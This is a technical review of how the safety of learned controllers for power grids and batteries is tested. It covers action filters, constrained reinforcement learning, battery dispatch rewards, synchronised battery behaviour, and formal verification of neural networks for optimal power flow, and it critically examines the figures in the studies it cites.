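All four controllers survived all 200 steps, including the flat policy without a filter, so survival does not show which design is best or whether the grid needed a controller at all. The peak loadings are slightly more informative. Adding the filter to the two-level policy lowered the average peak from 0.98 to 0.87, but the "filter only" controller had a higher peak than the flat policy, 0.91 against 0.88. The reason for this difference is unclear because Malik describes the "filter only" controller as the flat policy plus the filter in one section and as random actions plus the filter in another.

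In a further test on an unnamed grid, the average survival was 190.2 steps, so at least one of the 20 episodes ended early.

Malik gives no number of episodes for the larger grid, and the paper's stated default is five. If a controller survives all n episodes, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 5 this is 45%, and for n = 20 it is 14%. Running hundreds of episodes would take little computation and bring the figure down to about 1%, but the result would still cover only the kinds of situation that the simulator generates. Mathematical proofs can cover every input within a range, though only for narrower questions.

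Malik also does not explain how a neural network built for the inputs and actions of a 20-line grid could run on one with 59 lines. The published text still contains an instruction to replace two figures with the charts from a draft. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its numbers, but the weakness of the one-step test follows from the algorithm itself.

### Building safety into training

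A filter corrects a policy after it has made a bad choice. The alternative is to train the policy to make fewer of them, by adding a safety cost for each broken limit. Training then aims for the highest value of

expected reward − λ × (expected safety cost − tolerated cost)

and raises λ for as long as the cost stays above the tolerated level. The policy learns to avoid situations in which it will soon run out of safe actions, which a one-step filter cannot do. But the limit applies to an average over many steps, so any single action may still overload a line.

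In the first results, a policy that Marchesini and colleagues trained this way on their 14-substation grid kept the grid running for less time than an ordinary policy and overloaded lines more severely. They suspect that the constraints made learning too hard.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, used a language model to help train a grid-control policy. During training, their program stores each situation, the action taken and the result. Every 200 training steps, it sends some of the low-reward examples to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, with a description of the overloaded lines and abnormal voltages. The language model suggests a different switching action, and Grid2Op simulates it from the same starting point. The program stores the new result alongside the old one, and the policy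 learns from both. The language model is not used after training, so it cannot send a bad command to the grid.

| Training method | Steps survived, 36 substations | Steps with an overload | Steps survived, 118 substations | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 518 | 2.49% | 92 | 1.03% |
| Language model, no safety cost | 619 | 1.38% | 190 | 0.85% |
| The same with a safety cost | 684 | 1.50% | 271 | 0.49% |
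| Full method of Zhang and colleagues | 1,028 | 0.82% | 357 | 0.42% |
| Physics-based rules instead of a language model | 514 | 0.45% | 69 | 0.94% |

The full method kept both grids running longest, and on the larger grid it also had the fewest overloads. On the smaller grid, simple physics-based rules had about half the overload rate of the full method, but the grid collapsed in half the time. Using the language model increased training time from 5 hours to 35.

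These policies are still far from safe. The best one kept the 118-substation grid running for about 30 hours on average before it collapsed. The test description also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues mention ten test episodes of 864 steps, yet report an average survival of 1,028 steps.

The policy is meant to be penalized whenever its predicted safety cost exceeds a tolerated level, which Zhang and colleagues set at 1. But they also design the prediction to stay between 0 and 1, so the penalty would never apply. The safety cost could then influence the policy only indirectly, through a part of the network that its two predictions share. The published tolerance of 1 may be a misprint. If it is correct, most of the improvement probably came from the revised examples and not from the safety cost.

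Filtering and safety-aware training could work well together, because the training would keep the grid away from dead ends and the filter would catch many of the remaining bad actions. Neither paper tests this combination, and their results are hard to compare. Even the weakest method in the table lasted 514 steps on a 36-substation grid, which suggests Malik's limit of 200 steps was too short to tell good controllers from bad ones. A fair comparison would run both approaches on the same grid for at least a simulated week, count every overload and collapse, and include a controller that does nothing.

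## Simulation tests of learned battery dispatch

A single battery is far easier to simulate than a transmission grid. The simulator mainly tracks how much energy the battery holds, so a filter can check a proposed action with one line of arithmetic instead of a power-flow calculation. Researchers can also calculate afterwards what a controller with perfect foresight would have earned and compare a learned policy's earnings with that.

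### The dispatch equations

Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, write the stored energy E after each time step as

new E = old E + (ηc × c × Δt) − (d × Δt ÷ ηd)

Here c and d are the charging and discharging power, Δt is the length of the time step, and ηc and ηd are the efficiencies in each direction. At 95% efficiency each way, a battery that draws 100 megawatt-hours from the grid stores 95 and can later deliver 90.25. Stored energy must stay between a minimum and a maximum, neither c nor d may exceed the inverter's rating, and the battery can't charge and discharge at once.

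The usual reward for a step is revenue minus wear:

reward = (price × energy sold) − (price × energy bought) − (w × energy moved)

Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, set the wear cost w at $10 per megawatt-hour charged or discharged, as a rough stand-in for ageing. With that figure and the efficiencies above, energy bought at $20 has to sell for more than $43 to make a profit.

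### What an incomplete reward leaves out

Chen, Kuo and Ou simulated a 10-megawatt-hour battery on New York prices from April to June 2020, when pandemic restrictions were in force and the average daily price spread was only 28% of its level in the training data. A controller that maximised trading revenue and ignored battery wear moved 77 megawatt-hours in an average two-week run. Their figures imply that it took in about $86 and caused $771 of wear, which is about $685 worse than leaving the battery idle.

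Calculations also often omit the value of the energy left in the battery when they end. If the reward gives that energy no value, the best strategy is to sell all of it before the end at any price above the wear cost. *Multi-market value-stacking* (Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder, 2026) corrects for this when comparing plans for successive four-hour blocks by adding the change in stored energy multiplied by the median price in the next block. A plan that ends with 5 megawatt-hours less stored energy than it started with therefore loses €500 when that price is €100 per megawatt-hour.

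The New York study has no such correction, which affects its main result. Its learned controller earned $18.04 per two-week run in the spring test. Each charge and discharge cycle cost $20 per megawatt-hour in battery wear, and the forecast price spread never reached $20, so buying low and selling high could hardly be profitable. The learned policy proposed charging in only 36 of 33,600 decisions, and an advisory rule cancelled all 36. The whole profit therefore came from selling energy the battery already held at the start of each run, which an owner could do only once.

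A reward can also omit reserve duties. In Belgium, a battery that has sold frequency support must be able to deliver it in full for 25 minutes in either direction. A 20-megawatt-hour battery that has sold 6 megawatts of support must therefore keep 6 × 25/60 = 2.5 megawatt-hours in store and the same amount of empty space, which leaves 15 megawatt-hours for trading. A policy rewarded only for trading would use the reserved energy whenever prices were high. The shortfall might go unnoticed until the grid needed the support, as at Hornsdale.

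### Penalties, adjustable prices and corrected actions

The simplest way to keep a policy within a limit is to deduct a fixed penalty from its reward for breaking it. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) does this in proportion to how much of each request the simulator has to cut off. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems, also combines trading profit, battery wear and a penalty in one reward.

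The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. A penalty of €200 for each megawatt-hour below the floor would be enough on most days, but the highest German wholesale price of 2025 was €583. At that price, a stored megawatt-hour sells for €554 after losses, so breaking the limit still earns €354 after the penalty. A penalty works reliably only if it is higher than the most a controller could gain by relaxing the limit by one unit, which economists call the limit's shadow price.

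Shadow prices also differ from site to site. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated heating and cooling, where the limit is a comfortable temperature range. A penalty that matched a strict limit almost exactly in 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the strict limit in 48 new buildings. A penalty about a third as large scored 7.5% worse in training and 379% worse in the new buildings. A battery owner who tunes a penalty on last year's prices likewise risks worse results when prices change.

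Constrained training, which the grid studies in the previous section also tried, adjusts the penalty automatically. After each round, the program updates the price λ on violations:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured violation − tolerated violation)

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, warn that this adjustment can be unstable. Averaging can also hide serious breaches. A battery that falls 5 megawatt-hours below its floor in one hour out of 100 has an average violation of only 0.05 megawatt-hours.

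The alternative to penalizing violations is to correct each action to the nearest permitted one. If a battery holds 12 megawatt-hours, must keep at least 10, and is asked to discharge 20 megawatts for an hour, the program cuts the request to 1.9 megawatts. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares overriding actions with an adjustable penalty on standard control problems. With the penalty, the best saved policy for a simulated quadcopter had a hard violation rate of 35%, and the final policy had a rate of 59%. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the best policy had almost no hard violations. Overriding had none on any task because it is designed to prevent them.

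Correction has its own drawback, as the learned controllers in the building study show. All figures are in thousandths per step, and lower is better.

| How training treats the limit | Comfort loss, early | Comfort loss, late | Total loss, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Adjustable price | 21.3 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Corrected actions | 0.14 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

"Early" means after about 50,000 steps and "late" means after 3 million. Correction kept the buildings comfortable from the start, but the policy later began wasting energy. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues haven't identified the cause, but they suspect that training credited the policy for the action it requested rather than the corrected action the building received. The late figures come from only two runs of each method.

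Masking avoids this mismatch by removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Chen, Kuo and Ou use a mask, with correction as a backup. When they switched the mask off, about a third of the policy's requests in the spring test were infeasible, and correction caught them all. Without either layer, the battery broke its limit on how fast power may change about 23 times in 6,720 decisions. With both, they recorded no violations. Because the policy was trained with the mask, it may never have learned to avoid forbidden actions itself, so the counts without the mask probably overstate how badly a policy trained without one would behave.

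*Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) sensibly uses a map of permitted actions to enforce the hard limits, and uses the reward only to rank those actions. The reward favours low battery power and a charge near a reference level. A mistake in the reward can therefore waste money or battery life, but it can't make the controller choose an action that the map forbids.

### The conventional rival

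Model predictive control (MPC), which doesn't need a learned policy, forecasts the next day or so, calculates the best plan within the limits, carries out the first action and then replans with new information. *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) uses MPC to simulate a 1.1-megawatt battery at the University of Queensland, which trades using the Australian market operator's price forecasts. Those forecasts include no measure of uncertainty, so the plan can go badly wrong when prices jump.

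| Test | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese business, 2023, yearly saving | Perfect foresight | €7,734 |
| | MPC, assuming each day repeats the last | €7,675 |
| | Learned policy | −€1,284 |
| New York prices, spring 2020, profit per two weeks | No trading | $0 |
| | Fixed price thresholds | −$259 |
| | MPC ignoring wear | −$686 |
| | MPC including wear | $23 |
| | Learned policy with mask and advice | $18 |
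| Belgian market, 2022, yearly profit | Learned policy, best fixed reserve commitment | €2.84 million |
| | Learned policy, varying reserve commitments | €3.06 million |

In the Portuguese test, the learned policy did worse than having no battery at all, even though Hussain and colleagues tested it on the year it had trained on. The program clipped the policy's actions to the physical limits, so the policy could not break them. Hussain and colleagues blame missing forecasts, short training and a reward that counts only immediate costs. The last explanation is less convincing, because training maximised the sum of rewards over time and gave costs a day ahead 91% of their full weight. Model predictive control also had an easy task, because the tariff was fixed and known in advance and it only had to predict demand and sunshine.

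The amounts in euros need checking. If a saving of €7,734 is 24.6% of the bill, the bill without a battery would be about €31,400. But the site used 143.8 megawatt-hours in the year, which would cost only €28,760 even if it had no solar panels and bought every unit at the peak price. The ranking may well stay the same after a correction, but the amounts are too unreliable to support an investment decision.

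The New York comparison was closer. The gap between MPC and the learned policy was about $5, while the profits of the five separately trained policies had a standard deviation of $10. The learned policy was slower, taking 2.5 milliseconds per decision compared with 1.5 for MPC. It never charged the battery in the spring test, so its clean safety record there is little evidence of how safely it would run a battery that is used heavily every day.

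The Belgian study doesn't compare its controller with MPC. Hendrickx and colleagues argue that learning suits this market better because prices and frequency change too fast to forecast well. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Their 7.56% gain is an upper bound because they chose the varying commitments with hindsight. They report that the controller kept to its limits but don't count breaches. Their override acts after frequency support has pushed the charge outside the permitted band, so brief breaches must be possible.

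Violation counts also depend on the simulator. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), another benchmark, moves any out-of-range value back to the nearest allowed one and records the size of the violation. Without that record, a battery in such a simulator could never appear to fall below its minimum charge.

### When the estimate of charge is wrong

Every method so far relies on knowing how much energy the battery holds. Real controllers work from an estimate of that amount, but none of the three battery studies describes any error in the figure its controller receives.

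Suppose a 100-megawatt-hour battery holds 55 megawatt-hours, but the estimate is 65 and the floor is 10. The controller proposes delivering 50 megawatts for an hour. At 95% efficiency this draws 50 ÷ 0.95 = 52.6 megawatt-hours, so the predicted final charge is 12.4 megawatt-hours. The filter approves the action because 12.4 is above the floor. The actual final charge would be 2.4 megawatt-hours, unless the battery management system disconnects the battery first. That system also monitors cell voltage, so it may detect the low charge even when the estimate is wrong. If it disconnects the battery exactly at the floor, the grid loses 50 megawatts without warning after about 51 minutes.

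A margin of 10 megawatt-hours solves the problem. The controller treats 20 megawatt-hours as the floor, which leaves 45 to use and limits delivery to 45 × 0.95 = 42.75 megawatts. The battery then finishes at exactly 10 megawatt-hours.

That safety has a price. German wholesale electricity averaged €89 per megawatt-hour in 2025, with a mean daily spread of €124, according to Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*. Assume that the battery buys at €27 and sells at €151 once a day, which is half the spread on either side of the average. The 10 megawatt-hours it can no longer use would have earned

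(9.5 × €151) − (10.5 × €27) ≈ €1,150 a day

or about €420,000 a year before wear. This is one-ninth of the battery's trading profit, because the margin takes 10 of the 90 megawatt-hours above the floor. The true cost would be somewhat lower, since a battery this size needs more than an hour to empty and can't sell everything at the best price.

If the charge estimate is too low, a battery that reads 85% may be at 95%, in the range where many of the South Korean fires began. An owner who wanted to cover errors of 15 megawatt-hours at both ends would give up a third of the usable range. Better measurement is therefore worth a lot of money, and a better dispatch policy can't replace it.

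### Many batteries, one price

The tests above treat prices as given. That is reasonable for one small battery, but if thousands respond to the same price, they will all tend to charge in the same cheap hour. This can happen even if they run different software, because excellent controllers from different companies will tend to pick the same hour when that hour is best for each battery alone.

Hirth reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries. Almost all showed new peaks in local demand, but none modelled the effect of the batteries' charging on the wholesale price. Hirth then simulated 100 German homes, half of them with a 4-kilowatt battery. Fifty such batteries charging together draw 200 kilowatts, more than the 100 homes' ordinary peak of about 170. When charging did not affect prices, the batteries raised the local peak by 83%, and all of them charged or discharged at full power together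 in 169 hours of the year. When charging raised prices in cheap hours, the batteries spread out their charging. They were fully synchronised in only 7 hours, and the local peak was 6% lower than with no batteries.

This is good evidence that simulations with fixed prices exaggerate the danger, but the reassuring result depends on batteries being spread evenly across the country. If the same local concentration occurs in half as many districts, the national price responds less and the local charging peak is about 41% higher. Electric cars, which have larger batteries and chargers, raised the peak by 24% even with responsive prices. Hirth also assumes that electricity retailers predict their customers' response correctly. If the batteries are identical and the price is announced the day before, they can all charge in the same slightly cheaper hour. If retailers then allow for this, the batteries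 may all charge in another hour instead.

The effect also appeared in a randomised British field trial that Hirth reviews. The trial put 708 home batteries on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and grid imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the homes' earlier evening peak. The tariff was fixed in advance, so the price could not rise with demand.

Faster markets can produce swings instead of a single peak. Suppose a grid is 100 megawatts short, and 300 megawatts of batteries discharge whenever the latest published price signals a shortage and charge when it signals a surplus. A third of the batteries could cover the shortage, but they all discharge, leaving the grid with 200 megawatts too much. A minute later the price reverses, they all charge, and the grid is 400 megawatts short.

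A similar problem has occurred in the Netherlands, where companies that manage home batteries earn money by "passive balancing", deliberately departing from their planned position when the price for correcting imbalances makes it profitable. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025), a master's thesis that used data from the energy company Zonneplan, reports that sudden, simultaneous use of this strategy led to oscillations between shortage and surplus. Zonneplan's revenue from passive balancing has declined since August 2024, mainly because charging became more expensive and partly because of the oscillations. The thesis does not separate the batteries' contribution from that of other equipment. It also does not report that learned controllers were involved, and a simple rule that follows the price would be enough to cause the oscillations.

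Banning passive balancing may not work. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) found in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the rules forbid it. The practice also has benefits, because cheap equipment can correct an imbalance before the grid operator has to pay for reserves. The researchers recommend clear, stable and timely price information to prevent overcorrection.

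Ramp limits reduce the swings by slowing changes in each battery's output. If the 300 megawatts of batteries in the example can change output by only 10% of their rating per minute, the shortage shrinks to 70, 40 and then 10 megawatts. After that, the grid alternates between 20 megawatts too much and 10 too little. Modo Energy, a market research firm, finds that the largest frequency deviations occur when hourly and quarter-hourly market periods change, because many plants change output together. It estimates that spreading each change over 15 minutes would cut battery revenue by about 10%. Britain used to apply a much stricter rule to some batteries that had sold frequency support, limiting certain changes to 5% of the contracted volume per minute. Modo Energy (2024) estimated that removing this rule could raise revenue by up to 12%. Any such limit should cover only trading, because a battery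 has to respond within seconds when supporting the frequency.

Varying the batteries' response times would cost less. If a third of the batteries in the example reacted first and the others waited for the next price, the first group would close the gap and the rest would not need to respond. This works only if the delays differ enough for the price to update in between. Each owner, however, has an incentive to be in the fast group.

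The Dutch grid operator, TenneT, would prefer batteries to follow its instructions, because it can then call on 100 megawatts when it needs 100. In van Rooij's simulations, selling this service consistently earned more than passive balancing, so owners may need little persuasion. However, the service doesn't relieve an overloaded local cable, because the national balance may require power where the cable is full. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an imbalance price that depends on local congestion. In tests, this price reduced peak flows in congested areas and still let batteries elsewhere help balance the grid.

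## Mathematical guarantees for neural networks in grid optimisation

Simulations test a controller on only a sample of situations. For a neural network with a narrower task, engineers can sometimes prove an upper limit on its errors for every input in a stated range. Much of this work on power grids concerns optimal power flow.

### The calculation that operators want to speed up

The full version of optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest generator outputs within every physical limit, uses the equations for alternating current. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, give the equation for active power at each bus, or node, i:

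generation − demand = Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ |Yᵢⱼ| cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − δᵢⱼ)

Here v is the voltage at a bus, θ is the timing of the voltage's cycle expressed as an angle, and |Y| and δ describe the electrical connections between buses. A similar equation with a sine covers reactive power. Because these equations multiply voltages together and take sines and cosines, a solver has to approach the answer in repeated steps, and it is hard to check whether a cheaper one exists.

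Engineers often use a simpler version called DC optimal power flow, even though the grid still carries alternating current. It treats all voltages as constant, which makes every equation linear and the problem quicker to solve. However, it can't detect a voltage problem like the one that blacked out Spain.

A neural network trained on solved cases replaces a conventional solver's repeated steps with a few rounds of multiplication and addition, so operators could compare thousands of possible situations at once.

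### How far the worst case lies from the average

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to solve the DC version on seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. They generated 100,000 demand patterns for each grid, letting every load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The average error in the generator outputs was below 1% on every grid. They then calculated the largest violation that any demand pattern in the range could cause. On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum load of 4,242 megawatts, the results were:

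| Measure | Generator limit exceeded by | Line limit exceeded by |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the test patterns | 8 MW | 1 MW |
| Largest among all 100,000 patterns | 149 MW | 16 MW |
| Calculated worst case | 998 MW | 511 MW |

The worst case for generators equals 23.5% of the grid's maximum load, and the worst line overload is almost 33 times the largest in the data. On the 57-bus grid, however, the same method showed that no demand pattern in the range would overload a line.

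The data missed the worst cases because they lay at the edges of the range, where random samples rarely fall. Suppose a large violation occurs only when ten particular loads, out of the 99 on the 118-bus grid, are all in the top tenth of their range. If the loads vary independently, one pattern in 10 billion meets that condition, so a sample of 100,000 patterns has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one.

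Later studies found similar gaps between typical and worst-case results. For economic dispatch, a related problem, *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that networks can come within 1% of the lowest cost on average, while their worst results are orders of magnitude further from it. For one network in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), the largest violation of the generators' reactive power limits was more than 12 times the median. That maximum comes from test cases, so the true worst case could be larger.

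### Searching a whole range of inputs

Neural network verification looks for the largest violation over every input in a range, including inputs nobody has sampled. Most networks in this research consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z).

The exact method gives each neuron an on-or-off variable b, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

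output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ U × b, output ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

L and U are the lowest and highest values z can take. Setting b to 0 forces the output to 0, and setting it to 1 forces the output to equal z. The whole network then becomes part of an ordinary optimisation problem, and a commercial solver can look for the input that causes the largest violation.

A small example shows what this achieves. Suppose a network calculates the loading of a line as

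y = 0.5 + 0.8 max(0, x) − 0.8 max(0, x − 0.5)

where x is the output of a wind farm as a share of its maximum, between 0 and 1. The line is overloaded if y exceeds 1. A quick way to bound y is to take the highest possible value of each term separately, which gives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.3. This proves nothing, because it assumes that the wind farm is at full output in one term and at half output or less in the other.

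In the exact method, the first neuron needs no variable because x is never negative. When the second neuron is off, x is at most 0.5, so y = 0.5 + 0.8x is at most 0.9. When it is on, y = 0.5 + 0.8x − 0.8(x − 0.5) = 0.9. The maximum is therefore 0.9, which proves that the line stays within its limit for every x in the range.

The networks of Venzke and colleagues have 150 neurons, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, and a laptop needed only about five minutes per network on average to bound the violations. But the researchers also simplified the problem by fixing the state of any neuron that was always on or always off in their 100,000 samples, which removed more than half of the variables. The search excludes any input that would switch one of those neurons, so the true worst case could be larger than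 the published one.

A faster method calculates guaranteed bounds without trying the combinations. It replaces each neuron with a straight line that is certain to lie above or below it. In the example, the second neuron's output is never less than a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. That gives

y ≤ 0.5 + 0.8x − 0.8a(x − 0.5)

which is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1.3 − 0.4a. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1.3 again, and a slope of 1 gives 0.9. The program adjusts the slopes to make the bound as tight as it can.

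In a larger network, the bounds stay somewhat loose whatever slopes are used. The program then splits the range into parts and bounds each one separately, since straight lines fit better over a short distance. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading program of this kind, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The search ends when the program proves that the limit holds, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

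### From linear equations to alternating current

The exact method works well for the DC version because all the equations are linear. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) used it to evaluate networks trained with the grid's equations built in. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) covered the DC version on a grid with 1,354 buses, but bounded only the excess cost and allowed the solver up to six hours per problem.

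Guarantees are much harder to obtain for alternating current. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier team that could not determine the worst line flow on a 39-bus grid within five hours. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis instead solved an easier problem whose answer is never below the true value. This let them bound how far a neural network could deviate from the alternating-current equations on grids with up to 200 buses. But the neural networks only predicted power flows and did not choose generator outputs.

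Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved verification into the training itself. Ordinary training penalises a network for the violations it causes on the training examples. Their method adds a penalty based on the guaranteed bound for the whole input range:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × average worst-case bound

The program needs straight-line bounds for the physics as well as for the neurons. For example, a voltage with components a and b has size √(a² + b²). During training, the program replaces this with the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller one, which is never too low and at most about 8% too high. Training starts without the new penalty, then adds bounds on voltages and line currents after 50 rounds and on generators after 300.

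After training, the researchers measured the worst case with the full verification program. Because the program can only confirm or reject a proposed limit, they tried a series of limits, halving the remaining interval each time, for up to 100 seconds on the smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones. They treated a limit as unproven if the program ran out of time on it, so the published figures are safe upper bounds but may be far too high.

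The table gives results for neural networks that predict the voltage at every bus, with the figure for ordinary training first and worst-case training second. Power is in per unit, where 1 conventionally means 100 megawatts on these test grids. The cost score measures how close the neural network's generation cost is to that of a conventional solver.

| Grid | Generator output over limit | Voltage outside limit | Line flow over limit | Cost score | Training hours |
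|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 97.2% → 97.2% | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 99.9% → 98.8% | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 97.8% → 95.8% | 5.9 → 8.0 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 97.4% → 98.8% | 19.9 → 28.3 |

The bounds fell sharply, training took up to 42% longer, and the effect on cost was small and mixed. The trained networks ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver.

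### What the lower bounds mean

The figures for ordinary training can't be read as real dangers, because a violation of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 megawatts on a grid with a total demand of about 13,200 megawatts. Giraud and colleagues attribute such numbers to loose bounds and the time limit. The largest generator violation they found in 5,000 test patterns on that grid was 0.75 per unit with ordinary training and 0.76 with worst-case training. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.75 and 3,820 per unit for the network with ordinary training, and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the one with worst-case training.

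Worst-case training made the networks easier to bound, but it is less clear whether it made them safer. Some test results got worse. The largest line violation on the 300-bus grid rose from 0.13 to 0.36, and the largest voltage violation on the 793-bus grid rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

The improved bounds are also too weak for a control room. A guarantee that voltage will never be more than 0.35 per unit outside its limits is of little use when, in Spain, the difference between the usual European limit and a dangerous voltage was about 0.04 per unit. The paper describes its work as the first complete verification of all operational limits for large networks of this kind, but "complete" here means that it calculated a bound for every type of limit. In the table, only the line flows on the 57-bus grid are proven to stay within their limits.

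The predicted voltages also do not exactly match the demand given to the neural network. With worst-case training, the average match at individual loads on the 793-bus grid fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The bound on line flows applies only to the flows implied by the predicted voltages. If customers draw a different amount of power, the real flows will differ, and the proof does not cover the difference.

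A second design avoids this problem by having its network predict only the generators' outputs and voltages. A conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid, so supply and demand balance exactly. This design is still 40 to 140 times as fast as a full solver. But the conventional program works in repeated steps that the verifier can't analyse, so nobody has bounded the line flows. In tests on the 300-bus grid, the largest violation of a line limit was 1.20 per unit with ordinary training and 1.77 with worst-case training.

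Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can cap generator settings at their limits. Other plants must then make up the difference, which changes the flows on the lines. When Khandelwal and colleagues capped a neural network's outputs in this way on a 118-bus grid, their tests showed no limit violations, but an average imbalance of 0.04 per unit remained.

### Results from 2026

No result published by late 2026 appears to prove bounds for a neural network on an alternating-current grid with more than 793 buses. The grids that neural networks can handle have grown faster than the grids that proofs cover. *GridSFM* (2026) covers a model of the Texas grid with about 2,000 buses, but it reports violations averaged over all elements, including those within their limits. If one line out of 3,000 is overloaded by 30% and the rest are fine, that average is 0.01%. *LUMINA* (2026), a set of benchmark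 tests, also averages its main violation score over the test samples.

Khandelwal and colleagues kept the network small instead. They started with very few neurons and added ten per layer at a time until the results stopped improving. On the 118-bus grid, their network needed 50 neurons per layer, while the comparison networks had 472, and its solutions came closer to the lowest cost. Verification effort grows quickly with network width, so the smaller network should be easier to verify, but they did not run a verifier to confirm this.

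Verification programs are also improving. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best program in this annual contest settled 68 of 69 questions about alternating-current optimal power flow. The program proved 62 limits and found violations of six others. The designers had chosen questions for which a simple automated search found no violation, so those six again show that testing can miss failures. However, the questions covered only changes around a single demand pattern, which is much easier than covering the full range of demand.

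### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one trained network, one range of inputs and one set of equations. A supplier that retrains the network needs a new proof.

The studies by Venzke and colleagues and Giraud and colleagues covered loads between 60% and 100% of their reference values. Demand on a mild spring night can fall below that range, and rooftop solar panels can push the net demand at a bus below zero. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the problem then often had no solution without cutting off customers, so the proof does not cover the loads at which an emergency may begin. The range is also too wide in one respect, because it lets each load vary independently and includes combinations that would never occur. Engineers could get tighter bounds by adding realistic limits on how loads vary together.

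The equations describe a grid in a steady state. They leave out oscillations, the timing of protective devices and the speed at which generators can change their output. A proof based on them could not have covered the rapid voltage rise in Spain.

The proofs also assume a fixed set of lines. The 118-bus grid has 186, so covering the loss of any single line would take 187 proofs, including one for the intact grid. Covering the loss of any two would take another 17,205. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses one network for many line losses and calculates a bound for each, to reduce this work. If engineers know how large measurement errors can be, they can account for them by treating each error as an extra input. Otherwise, a proof holds for the measured demand, which may differ from the actual demand.

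The verifier may also give wrong results. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winning program had one result that was incorrect or lacked the required evidence, and the program in fourth place had 94. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future programs should have to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Combining a narrow proof with checks during operation

A proof with many conditions can still be useful if a separate program checks that the conditions hold. Before accepting the neural network's answer, the program would confirm that demand is within the proven range and that the lines in service are the ones the proof assumes. If either check failed, a conventional solver would compute the answer instead.

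How often the solver would be needed depends on the range of loads the network is used for. Venzke and colleagues found that on three of their grids, the worst cases shrank to less than a fifth of their size when the network was used only for loads between 68% and 92%. But if the 99 loads on the 118-bus grid varied independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them would be inside that narrower range would be 0.6⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10²². Real loads rise and fall together, so the true chance is much higher, but a single factory with an unusual load could still require a switch to the solver. Training the network on a wider range than it will be used for would avoid this, but the wider range would include loads for which the problem often has no solution.

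The program could also check each answer directly by calculating the resulting flows. Giraud and colleagues' second design already includes one such calculation and is still 51 times as fast as a full solver on the 118-bus grid. Also checking the flows after the failure of each line would take 186 more calculations and eliminate that speed advantage, although a conventional solver's answer would need the same checks.

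A proof is useful even when software checks every answer, because a check only detects a bad answer after the network has produced it. A proof made in advance establishes a limit on how bad the answers can get, so planners know how much spare capacity to keep while the solver catches up. If a proof attempt fails and produces an input that causes a violation, developers can add that input to the training data.

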